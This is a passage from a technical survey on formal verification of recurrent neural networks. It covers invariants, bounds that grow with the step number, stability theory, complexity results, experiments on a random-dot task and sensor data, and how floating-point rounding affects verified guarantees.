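All three conditions depend on an input constraint. The first depends on earlier phases, whose inputs determine S. The second includes X explicitly. The third can depend on later phases, because a hidden state that is harmless now may lead to a forbidden output once the inputs change.

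For the scalar network h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t) with h_0 = 0 and inputs in [0, 1], the interval [0, 2] is invariant because the largest possible next state is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The interval is also a close fit, since the largest reachable state after k steps is 2 − 2·0.5^k, which approaches 2.

Now let a new phase restrict the inputs to [0, 0.2]. The interval [0, 2] stays invariant, because the old phase already allowed all these inputs. (A wider range could break it. With inputs up to 1.5, the next state could reach 2.5.) But [0, 2] is now loose, since after k steps of the new phase the upper limit is

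0.4 + 1.6·0.5^k

Suppose states of 0.5 or more are forbidden from the fifth step of the new phase onwards. An invariant that the verifier constructs when the phase changes cannot prove that the network avoids these states, because the first condition requires it to include the old states up to 2. After five steps of ordinary propagation, however, the set has shrunk to [0, 0.45]. This interval is invariant, since 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.425, so the proof covers a phase of any length. A verifier should therefore propagate for a few steps after a change of phase before looking for an invariant.

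A joint constraint needs an extra coordinate here too, because the second condition looks at only one step. Suppose the inputs lie in [0, 1] but two consecutive inputs may add up to at most 1. Let p be the previous input, starting at 0. The set of pairs with

0 ≤ p ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h ≤ (2/3)(1 + p)

is invariant. The next state is at most 1/3 + p/3 + x, and this is no more than (2/3)(1 + x) whenever p + x ≤ 1. The state therefore never exceeds 4/3, a limit that the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, … approach. Separate intervals for h and p would give only h ≤ 2, because they would allow the largest h to occur with p = 0.

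### Enlarging a polytope until it contains its image

Zhang and colleagues search for invariants while they propagate polytopes. They start from a polytope P and compute its exact image under one step. If P contains the image, P is invariant. Otherwise they enlarge P to include the image and repeat until P is either invariant or unsafe.

They enlarge P by shifting its faces. If a corner of the image violates an inequality a_i·y ≤ b_i, they raise b_i until the corner satisfies it, which moves the face outwards without tilting it. They then intersect the result with the smallest box around all the corners of P and the image to keep it bounded. The convex hull would be tighter, but it takes more computation and may need more rounds. Standard widening operators, which force such a search to end, can be too coarse because they may drop whole inequalities.

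Face-shifting does not guarantee that the search ends. In the scalar network with inputs in [0, 1], a search that starts from h = 0 gives upper limits of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach 2 but never reach it. An implementation can avoid this by shifting each face slightly further than necessary. For example, [0, 2.1] passes the test because the next state is at most 2.05.

The starting point also matters. In the two-neuron example with inputs in [−1, 1], the old states fill the box [0.1, 0.2] × [1.0, 1.2]. Shifting its faces gives [0, 0.26] × [0, 1.2], after which the upper limit for h_1 creeps up to 0.266, 0.2666 and so on. Suppose the verifier instead waits one step and starts from [0, 0.26] × [0, 0.26], which contains all the new states. One enlargement gives

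[0, 0.26] × [0, 0.678]

and the next states all lie in [0, 0.162] × [0.128, 0.678], so the search is over. This invariant proves that h_2 stays below 0.7 after the first step. The earlier start could never prove it, because every candidate had to include the old values of h_2.

In the random-dot task, a wrong choice appears only in the response phase, so Zhang and colleagues test each candidate invariant for the stimulus phase by running interval arithmetic from it through the response phase. They abandon the candidate if the resulting bounds cannot rule out a violation. This test takes little computation, but it can reject a safe set. After a rejection, the algorithm returns to the exact image of the original polytope and tries again one step later. A failed search takes time but adds no unreachable states, and the retries provide the few steps of propagation that a change of phase requires.

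Zhang and colleagues found that combining this search with merged polytopes often worsened overall performance. A merged polytope is already too large, so it is more likely to grow into the unsafe region. On the property about consistent evidence, exact propagation with invariants settled more ranges than any other method they tried. Star sets are less convenient here because checking whether one star contains another requires converting them back to inequalities and corners.

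### Bounds that grow with the step number

Some networks have no bounded invariant. If h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t) and the inputs lie in [−3, 3], the state can grow by 3 at every step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, handle such cases with bounds that depend on the step number. For each neuron they look for slopes α_l and α_u such that

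α_l (t − 1) ≤ h_(t−1) ≤ α_u (t − 1)

In this example the upper slope is 3. To prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps, they turn the recurrent network into a feed-forward one of almost the same size. The stored value h_(t−1) becomes an ordinary input, and the step number t becomes another. A feed-forward verifier then answers two questions:

- If h_(t−1) ≤ 3(t − 1), can the new state exceed 3t? It cannot, because one input adds at most 3, so the bound holds at every step.
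- If the bound holds and t is at most 5, can the output reach 16? It cannot, because the new state is at most 15.

Neither query grows with the horizon. For a single neuron, a binary search finds the right slope. If the first query fails, the slope is too small. If only the second fails, the bound is too weak, and the search tries a smaller slope.

Neurons in the same layer complicate the search because their bounds depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, the first neuron computes ReLU(m_1 + m_2 − x) from the two stored values, again with inputs in [−3, 3]. With upper slopes of 8 and 0, its bound passes the check, but the second neuron can be positive, so its slope of 0 is wrong. Raising that slope to 3 breaks the first bound, because at step 3 the sum can be 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, above the limit of 24. The paper raises the slope to 2 instead, which would not break the bound until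 step 4, although its example has only three steps. Jacoby and colleagues therefore solve one MILP for all the slopes in a layer, which makes the bounds as tight as possible. This MILP covers every step but only one layer, and it was never the slowest part in their experiments.

For networks with several layers, they work upwards, using the bounds for one layer to prove those for the next. A bound can be true at every step and still fail the check. In their example, a second layer adds up the states of the first, g_t = ReLU(g_(t−1) + h_t), and they propose g_(t−1) ≤ 9(t − 1). This is true for all five steps, but at step 4 the check has to allow g_3 = 27 together with h_4 = 12, and their sum of 39 exceeds the limit of 36. The smallest slope that passes is 12, which lets the output reach 63 at step 5. The true maximum is only 45, but a bound of 63 is too high to prove the paper's property that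 the output stays below 60.

Jacoby and colleagues allow input limits that change linearly with the step number t, such as 4t ≤ x_t ≤ 5t, and piecewise-linear limits if the user adds neurons. The user could encode the random-dot task's cue as ReLU(t − 60) − ReLU(t − 61), which is 0 up to step 60 and 1 from step 61. But the invariant would then need the same slopes in every phase.

They compared their tool, RnnVerify, with the 2019 unrolling tool on a small speaker-recognition network. At 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. They also ran 2,850 queries on six larger networks, of which 1,919 (67%) ended in a proof and 931 were inconclusive. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. Checking candidate invariants took 85% of the running time.

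The number of inputs proved robust, out of 25, usually fell as the horizon grew:

| Recurrent neurons | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

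Jacoby and colleagues explain that their bounds keep growing while the neurons' actual values usually do not. For example, for the scalar network h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t) with inputs in [0, 1], the smallest valid slope is 1, so the bound after 20 steps is 20, although the state never exceeds 2. Adding a constant term to the template would allow the bound h ≤ 2. Proofs over unlimited horizons also need such a term, because any positive slope eventually gives a useless bound.

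Each query tests only whether the label with the second-highest score can overtake the correct one; the other 18 labels are not checked. This could partly explain why RnnVerify's verdicts on the small network conflict with the exact star analysis of Tran and colleagues, but it does not readily explain why the verdicts stayed the same under a much larger perturbation.

### Agents that must stay within limits forever

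When a network controls an agent, its inputs depend on its own earlier actions, so an invariant has to cover the environment as well. Hosseini and Lomuscio give a method for properties of the form "always C", where C is a set of acceptable environment states. They assume that the environment has stayed in C so far, which limits what the agent can have observed, and derive the set of all actions the agent could take given those observations. If every such action leads from every state in C back into C, the environment can never leave C.

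For example, let the environment's state s lie in [0, 1] and let the agent compute h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_(t−1) + s_t), which is also its action a_t. The hidden state, and therefore the action, stays in [0, 2]. If the next environment state is 0.4s + 0.25a, it is at most 0.9, which proves that s stays in [0, 1] forever.

The method can fail on a safe system because it pairs every state with every action. Suppose the next state is instead max(0, 1.2s − 0.4a). Pairing s = 1 with a = 0 gives 1.2, so the check fails. But the agent's action is always at least s, so the true next state is at most 0.8s. The algorithm returns "false" in such cases, which means only that it found no proof.

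(The printed algorithm also needs repair. It assigns C, a set of environment states, to the network's last layer, whose values are actions. It also never checks that observations from C keep the hidden states inside the set it uses. An implementation should first construct an invariant for the hidden states under those observations.)

### Bounds from stability theory

Control theorists have long studied whether bounded inputs keep a system's state bounded. Bonassi and colleagues review two versions of this property for recurrent networks. The first, input-to-state stability, means that

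‖h_k‖ ≤ β(‖h_0‖, k) + γ(largest input size up to step k)

where β fades to zero as k grows and γ depends only on the size of the inputs. For the scalar network this becomes h_k ≤ 0.5^k h_0 + 2·(largest input). After a change of phase, the verifier can restart the bound from the current state. If the state is at most 2 and the new inputs are at most 0.2, the bound is 0.4 + 2·0.5^k, close to the exact limit of 0.4 + 1.6·0.5^k.

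The second version, incremental stability, compares two runs of the same network. Their states must end up close together if their inputs are close, wherever the runs started. The two-neuron network has this property, because the absolute values in each row of W_h add up to at most 0.7 and a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. The largest difference between two states therefore shrinks to at most 0.7 of its size at each step, while the new inputs add at most 0.2 times their own difference. After k steps it is at most

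0.7^k·(initial difference) + (2/3)·(largest input difference)

If the two runs start from the same state, perturbing every input by up to 0.01 therefore moves neither neuron by more than 0.0067 at any horizon.

For LSTM and GRU networks, Bonassi and colleagues cite inequalities on the weights that guarantee both kinds of stability. Engineers can enforce these inequalities during training by penalizing weights that violate them. They should do so only if the real plant is stable in the same way, since otherwise the network may model it poorly.

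Incremental stability also conflicts with long-term memory, because it makes all runs with the same constant input approach the same state. In the response phase of the random-dot task, the inputs are constant and identical for both choices, so the state of an incrementally stable network would eventually no longer show which choice it had made. Input-to-state stability alone does not cause this problem.

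Stability bounds derived from weights can be very loose. To get a tighter output set, Bonassi and colleagues suggest sampling random starting states and input sequences and enclosing the resulting outputs in a scaled copy of a fixed convex shape. With

S ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

samples, the probability that a new random run leaves the set is below ε, with confidence 1 − β. (Here β is a number, not the function above.) For ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−6, this takes 2,964 samples. The guarantee covers a fixed horizon and random runs, so a rare input sequence could still cause a violation.

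Stability theory also supplies invariants with more useful shapes than boxes. For the earlier network that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, every disc centred on the fixed point is invariant, but no box is, because the rotation pushes its corners past its sides. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, compute invariant ellipsoids for a class of networks under feedback control. They look for a positive definite matrix P such that x^T P x falls at every step as long as it starts at 1 or less. The states with x^T P x ≤ 1 then form an ellipsoid that the system cannot leave, and every run that starts inside it converges to the origin. The conditions on P are convex, so a solver can also look for the ellipsoid with the largest volume.

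Conditions that hold for every starting state are often impossible to satisfy. La Bella and colleagues show that a common one requires the system to be stable even if all the activation functions output zero. This rules out controllers with integral action, which add up past errors. Their regional conditions drop this requirement but guarantee stability only inside the ellipsoid. The regional conditions apply to activation functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, but not to ReLU. They also assume the control input is a linear function of the state, so they do not cover an independent input that varies within a set.

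### What no algorithm can decide

All these methods fail on some safe networks, and the computational complexity of the problem makes this unavoidable. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study systems of the form x_(k+1) = N(x_k), where N is a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer and the state lies in [0, 1]^4. They ask whether some starting state in one convex region ever leads to another convex region. The difficulty depends on how the problem limits the number of steps:

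| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T, written as T marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

If the limit on the horizon is written in binary, the horizon can be exponentially long compared with the description of the problem. For example, a limit of one million needs only 20 binary digits. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of a NEXP-complete problem.

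The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The network stores a tape of 0s and 1s as one number in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 0, 1 becomes 0.13 in base 4, or 7/16. To read a symbol, the network multiplies the number by 4 and removes the leading digit.

Most numbers in a convex region contain other digits and so do not represent a tape. The fourth coordinate of the state becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to zero. This coordinate must be zero in the target region, so a run that reads an invalid digit cannot reach the target.

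The result assumes exact arithmetic and rational weights. N can have many layers, so the result does not show that a single recurrent layer of four neurons is this hard to verify. The network also receives no new input after the start, whereas Bollig's undecidability proof depends on a free choice of input sequence. Allowing inputs cannot make the general problem easier, because a constraint that fixes every input to zero gives the case without inputs.

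Without a step limit, the problem is undecidable even for a single starting state. Running the network will eventually reveal any violation, but no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe network. Some safe networks therefore have no safe invariant made of finitely many polytopes with rational corners. If every safe network had one, a program could decide the problem by running the network while testing all such sets one after another, until it found either a violation or an invariant.

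Bournez and colleagues show that verification is still NP-complete for networks of width six with smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid, if the horizon T is bounded and written in unary. This holds even if the verifier only has to distinguish cases where some output comes within δ of the target from cases where every output stays more than 2δ away.

The hardest cases rely on networks that magnify small differences. Each shift of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4^k ε after k shifts. Bournez and colleagues believe that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases do not arise for networks that never increase distances, but leave this as an open problem.

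A network that shrinks distances between hidden states is much easier to handle. In the two-neuron example, a verifier can start from the invariant [0, 0.26] × [0, 0.678] and propagate it exactly for 20 steps. The resulting set contains every state from step 20 until the phase ends. Since 0.7^20 is about 0.0008, each neuron's value in that set is within 0.0006 of one that the network can produce.

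## What has been verified, and what the proofs cover

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared polytopes, invariants and star sets on a single trained network with seven hidden neurons. The network runs for 110 steps of the random-dot task, in which it must output the direction of noisy evidence. The tools have since changed, but few later experiments combine such a long horizon with real changes of phase.

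### The random-dot results

The experiment used 30 evidence ranges, with three widths around each of the means ±0.001, ±0.032, ±0.128, ±0.512 and ±1.024. If every stimulus sample lies in a positive range, the network's decision must be 1, and if every sample lies in a negative range, it must be −1. Each method ran on a single processor thread with a limit of 100 minutes per range.

(Plain-text copies of the paper can lose its superscripts, so that the formula for the means, 2^h/1000, appears as 2h/1000. The mean of the violated ranges then reads 20/1000, or 0.02, when it is really 2^0/1000 = 0.001.)

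The property holds on 27 ranges and fails on the three with a mean of 0.001. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable because the network is continuous. Very weak evidence of either sign gives nearly the same output as no evidence, and that output cannot be both at least 0.5 and at most −0.5. The network's decision is −1 on all the negative ranges, so −1 seems to be its default.

The training encouraged the network to have a default. When the evidence is useless, ordinary squared error favours indecision, because an output of 0 gives an error of 1, while a guess of 1 or −1 gives an average error of 2. Subjects in the real experiment earn nothing if they don't respond, so Zhang and colleagues changed the error function. With the new function, an undecided output gives an error of about 0.71, and a guess averages 0.5.

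The table shows how many ranges each method solved, either by proving the property or by finding a violation. The easy ranges are those that interval arithmetic alone solves.

| Method | Easy (19) | Hard, positive (8) | Hard, negative (3) | All (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | 19 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Polytopes with merging and refinement | 19 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
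| Exact stars | 16 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Approximate stars | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

(The parts of the refinement row add up to 26, but the paper prints a total of 25. The average running times fit either six or seven solved positive ranges, so they don't show which number is wrong.)

All three polytope methods try interval arithmetic first, so they averaged 0.2 seconds on the easy ranges. For the same reason, only four of the plain polytope method's 23 results came from propagating polytopes. Exact stars timed out on three easy ranges and took about 0.3 seconds on each of the other 16.

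The invariant method solved 27 of the 30 ranges, including all those with positive evidence. Three of the positive ranges violate the property, so the 27 solved are not the same 27 on which the property holds. The three ranges the method missed have negative evidence, and the property holds on them. Both star methods proved the property on those three in half a second on average, so the invariant and exact star methods together settled all 30 ranges.

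The hard positive ranges produced too many pieces and the hard negative ones too many facets, so different methods did well on each. The exact star method has to keep every piece until the end, and it solved none of the hard positive ranges within the time limit. The polytope method can drop a piece once it lies inside a safe invariant. Dropping pieces this way cut its average time from 3,105 seconds to 1,134, counting each timeout as 6,000 seconds.

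On the hard negative ranges, stars had the advantage because they don't require listing the facets. Exact stars could hardly have finished 100 steps in half a second if the set had split into thousands of pieces, so these ranges probably produced few pieces, each with very many facets.

In this experiment, the approximate star method replaced a long list of stars with a box, which was too coarse for five of the eight hard positive ranges. The later method of Tran and colleagues uses the triangle relaxation instead.

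These results suggest that a verifier could start with interval arithmetic, then run the exact star method for a few seconds, and search for invariants only if both fail. This order would have settled every range in the experiment.

Of the 48 cases with one opposing spike, the invariant method solved 23, averaging 804 seconds per solved case, and exact stars solved 29, averaging 30 seconds. The summary doesn't separate proofs from violations, so it can't show how often a single strong sample can prevent the correct choice. The spikes came only at the first four stimulus steps, so at least 46 samples of ordinary evidence followed each one. A spike at the end would have no later evidence to offset it.

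(The paper also reports four uniquely solved cases for each method, which is impossible. With totals of 23 and 29, exact stars must have six more unique cases than the invariant method, and the average times confirm both totals. If the invariant method did have four, exact stars had ten, and the two methods together solved 33 of the 48 cases.)

### What an input constraint leaves out

The random-dot proofs cover only a tiny share of the trials that the task produces. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so even for the largest mean, 1.024, about 11% of samples fall outside the widest verified range, [0.63, 1.66]. A typical trial has five or six such samples out of 50, and only about 0.3% of trials have none. For a mean of 0.512, only 60% of samples fall inside that range, and all 50 do so in about one trial in 100 billion.

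Wider ranges do not solve the problem. To contain all the samples in 99% of trials, a range has to extend 3.7 standard deviations to each side of the mean. For a mean of 0.512, this gives [−0.60, 1.63], which also allows every sample to be negative. A good network outputs −1 for such samples, which violates the property.

A joint constraint on the samples and their average can exclude those sequences. The average of 50 samples has a standard deviation of 0.042, much smaller than that of a single sample. A constraint that requires each sample to lie in [−0.60, 1.63] and the average to be at least 0.40 covers more than 98% of trials with a mean of 0.512. This constraint is close to the average-evidence property that Zhang and colleagues defined but did not test.

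The property would still be demanding, because the constraint allows samples in any order, including sequences with all the negative evidence at the end, which almost never occur in random trials. A network that gives more weight to recent evidence might fail on such a sequence but perform well in practice.

The verified ranges also do not combine into a general rule such as "the network chooses 1 whenever all the evidence is above 0.02". The widest ranges around 0.032 and 0.128 are [0.020, 0.052] and [0.079, 0.208], so evidence of 0.06 lies in neither. More importantly, each proof applies only when all 50 samples come from the same range. No proof covers a sequence with one sample of 0.03 and another of 0.5, even though each value lies in a separate verified range.

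Within a single verified range, however, no choice or order of samples can make the network choose wrongly.

### Noise in sensor recordings

For sensor data, the input constraint can describe measurement error directly. Pal and colleagues studied two convolutional networks. One estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from its voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. Its training data come from a drive at 25 °C and its test data from −10 °C. The other network estimates the remaining life of a simulated turbofan engine from 17 features.

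Both networks apply the same filters at every step, so they accept sequences of any length. Pal and colleagues extended the star method to sequences of varying length, so users don't have to choose a fixed window. But every input sequence in the experiments had 30 steps.

The noise, on one feature or all of them and at the last step or every step, is a percentage of the mean value. The allowed error is 5% for the battery's charge and 10 units for the engine's remaining life, measured from the true value. Pal and colleagues then calculate two scores over 100 consecutive estimates:

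- Percentage robustness is the share of estimates whose computed range lies entirely within the allowed range.
- Percentage overlap robustness is the average share of the computed range that lies within the allowed range.

If the allowed range is [45, 55] and the computed range is [50, 60], the estimate adds nothing to the first score but counts as 50% in the second. Neither score is the probability of an acceptable output, because the computed range is an over-approximation and outputs need not spread evenly across it. A less precise verifier would also give lower scores for the same network.

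With noise on a single feature, the battery network scored 100% on both measures at every level up to 10%. With noise on all five features, the scores fell quickly:

| Noise | Percentage robustness | Overlap robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 73.87 |
| 5% | 0 | 35.95 |

These figures are the same for noise at the last step and at all 30, since the latest readings seem to dominate the estimate.

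The engine network scored only 13% at every noise level when the noise affected the last step. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network's estimates follow the true remaining life poorly. Because they centre the allowed range on the true value, an inaccurate estimate fails even without noise, which probably explains most of the failures. Centring the range on the network's noise-free estimate would separate sensitivity to noise from inaccuracy.

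Noise at every step did have an effect on this network. With one noisy feature, percentage robustness fell from 13% to 8% as the noise increased, and the average running time rose from 33 to 108 seconds. Pal and colleagues left out the case with noise on all 17 features at every step because it took too long. (They give the noise levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% in the text but as 1, 2.5 and 5 in the table.)

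### Hidden states that no real history produces

Agents that can observe only part of their environment often use a recurrent network as memory. Marzari and Marchesini object to verifying such agents with reachable sets, because these sets can contain hidden states that no real history of observations and actions produces.

For example, suppose an agent's hidden state adds up its observations, h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + o_t), starting from h_0 = 0. Each observation is 0 or 1, and in this environment every 1 is followed by a 0. After two steps, the hidden state can only be 0 or 1. Step-by-step propagation with the input set {0, 1} also gives 2 as a possible state, because it allows two 1s in a row.

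Suppose the agent acts wrongly only if h ≥ 3. The larger set still proves that it is safe after two steps. But if the agent acts wrongly at h = 2, the verifier reports a violation that can never occur. The objection therefore affects reported violations and inconclusive results, but not safety proofs. To confirm a violation, the verifier has to find a history that the environment can produce, which requires a model of the environment or a run in it.

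Marzari and Marchesini also argue that a yes-or-no verdict is uninformative, because two unsafe agents can differ greatly in how often they fail. Their method, RNN-ProVe, instead estimates the share of possible hidden states that lead to a wrong action:

1. During training, record the agent's hidden state together with the state of the environment.
2. Train a classifier to recognize which hidden states can occur in which environment states.
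3. For an environment state of interest, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Give the agent the matching observation and count how many of the accepted hidden states lead to a wrong action.

The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value, where

ε = ê + ε_c + ε_v

Here ê is the classifier's error rate on M examples that it did not train on, ε_c allows for uncertainty in that rate, and ε_v is the sampling error from N accepted hidden states. The required numbers are

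M ≥ ln(2/δ_c)/(2ε_c²) and N ≥ ln(2/δ_v)/(2ε_v²), with δ_c + δ_v = δ

If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, an error of 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence requires about 10,400 examples and as many accepted states. Halving ε_c and ε_v would take four times as many. (The paper's calculation prints ln(2000) where ln(4000) belongs, but its result is about right.)

Marzari and Marchesini tested agents with GRU memories in two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding obstacles, and in the other, two agents push a box together. They compared RNN-ProVe with uniform sampling, which skips the classifier, and with a baseline that combines their classifier with the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues. The table gives the estimated violation rates:

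| Task | GRU neurons | Linear bounds | Uniform sampling | RNN-ProVe | Error bound (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | timeout | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | not tested | not tested | 1.18% | 1.76% |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | not tested | not tested | 1.73% | 2.12% |

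On the smallest grid, uniform sampling overstated the violation rate by a factor of about 17, so including impossible hidden states can badly distort the result. This grid also allowed an exact test of which hidden states can occur. With that test, the baseline gave a violation rate of 1.44%, almost the same as with the classifier.

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every case. The baseline took 216 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the next, and exceeded its 45-minute limit on the largest. But the baseline had to measure the whole violating region, which is harder than proving that no violation exists, so these times do not measure how long a safety proof would take.

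In the last three rows, the error bound is larger than the estimate, so the results are compatible with no violations. More samples would reduce the bound only up to a point, since the classifier's own error accounts for 1.64 of the 2.61 percentage points on the 16 × 16 grid.

The stated guarantee also has a gap, because the classifier's error rate is measured on the held-out examples, while the estimate depends on errors among the hidden states it accepts. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepts about 12.7% of the random candidates. If it misjudges 1.64% of all candidates, wrongly accepted states could make up 13% of those accepted. That could shift the estimate by far more than the stated 2.61 points.

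Even an accurate percentage would not measure how often the agent fails in use, because it gives equal weight to common and rare hidden states. It also cannot replace a safety proof, because the samples may miss a small region of harmful states.

### From real numbers to floating-point code

The methods in the earlier sections prove statements about networks that compute with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round after nearly every operation, so their results can depend on the precision and the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

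This difference can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of operations on the machine that runs them. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour.

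The danger is much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a verifier that makes no rounding errors itself but assumes that the network computes in exact real arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers in single precision, Murray's search found false guarantees only for perturbations between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, and none at the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3.

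He then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes almost exactly cancel. In single precision, the large numbers cause rounding errors, and for 24 of the 9,549 images that the verifier had declared robust, the network classified a nearby image differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers invalidated 2.5% and 7.9% of the guarantees.

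PyRAT, the tool described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its bounds hold for the real-valued network despite the tool's own rounding. They don't account for rounding in the deployed network. This rounding mode works on CPUs but not on GPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduced GPUPoly, which also allows for rounding and reordering in the deployed network. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations. In Murray's tests, the allowance was so large in single precision that the published version could certify almost nothing on four of five image models. Murray's method adds a separate bound on the rounding error and loses far fewer guarantees. It covers only feed-forward networks with activation functions that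 can be computed without rounding, such as ReLU, so it does not apply to the sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM.

In a recurrent network, the effect of rounding depends on whether the network shrinks or magnifies differences between hidden states. Suppose each step adds an error of 6 × 10^−8, roughly the rounding error of a single-precision number near 1. If the network shrinks differences to 0.7 of their size at each step, as the two-neuron example does, the accumulated error never exceeds 2 × 10^−7. If it magnifies them by a factor of 1.1, the error can reach 0.008 after 100 steps. With a factor of 1.2, it can reach 25, and a proof about the real-valued network could not be relied on for the network computed with rounding.

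These are worst cases, and actual rounding errors partly cancel. But the random-dot network must magnify some differences, because it turns small differences in evidence into outputs of 1 and −1. The property still holds for the deployed network if the proof's margin is larger than the largest possible rounding error. For example, a verifier might show that the output is always at least 0.6 when the property requires 0.5, while rounding can change the output by at most 0.008.

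Another approach is to verify the program code, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on about 86%. The problems include Hopfield networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, with 4 to 64 neurons, but these run for at most four steps.

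Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, because anyone can run the deployed network on them. Manino and colleagues took 208 problems with known violations from a competition for real-valued verifiers and translated them into C code. In 206 of them, at least one reported counterexample still violated the property.

### How large the verified networks are

For some properties, Manino and colleagues note, real-valued verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons. The experiments on recurrent networks have been far smaller. The table lists some of the larger ones from the earlier sections, along with the random-dot network:

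| Experiment | Hidden neurons | Steps | Neurons × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-dot task (2020) | 7 | 110 | 770 |
| Speaker recognition with stars (2023) | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Image classification with GenBaB (2024) | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| Lunar lander (2025) | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| Image classification with DeepPrism (2026) | 128 | 4 | 512 |

The product in the last column is a rough measure of size, since an LSTM neuron involves several non-linear operations and a ReLU neuron only one. It is below 1,000 in every row. The experiments with more neurons have fewer steps, and the one with 110 steps has only seven neurons. By comparison, one LSTM layer with 1,024 neurons that reads 1,000 inputs has a product of about a million. Large language models have billions of parameters, and most use attention over earlier inputs instead of a recurrent hidden state, so the methods here do not apply to them directly.

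Errors in the bounds accumulate from step to step in a recurrent network, so the million-neuron results for other networks do not show that we can verify a recurrent network whose neurons multiplied by time steps equal a million. Manganaris and colleagues see a similar conflict in robotics, where the complexity that makes learned controllers useful also limits confidence in them.

Methods that use only a network's overall sensitivity can handle much larger models. Murray's verifier is one of them. It multiplies the largest allowed perturbation by a bound on how much the network can amplify it, then compares the result with the gap between the two highest class scores. Murray cites recent work that applies the same kind of check to models with billions of parameters.

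For a recurrent network, this bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. If differences can grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, a perturbation of the first hidden state can become almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The check would then certify an output that leads by 1 only against perturbations below about 0.00007. If differences shrink at every step, the bound improves with the horizon, and the check remains useful for long sequences.
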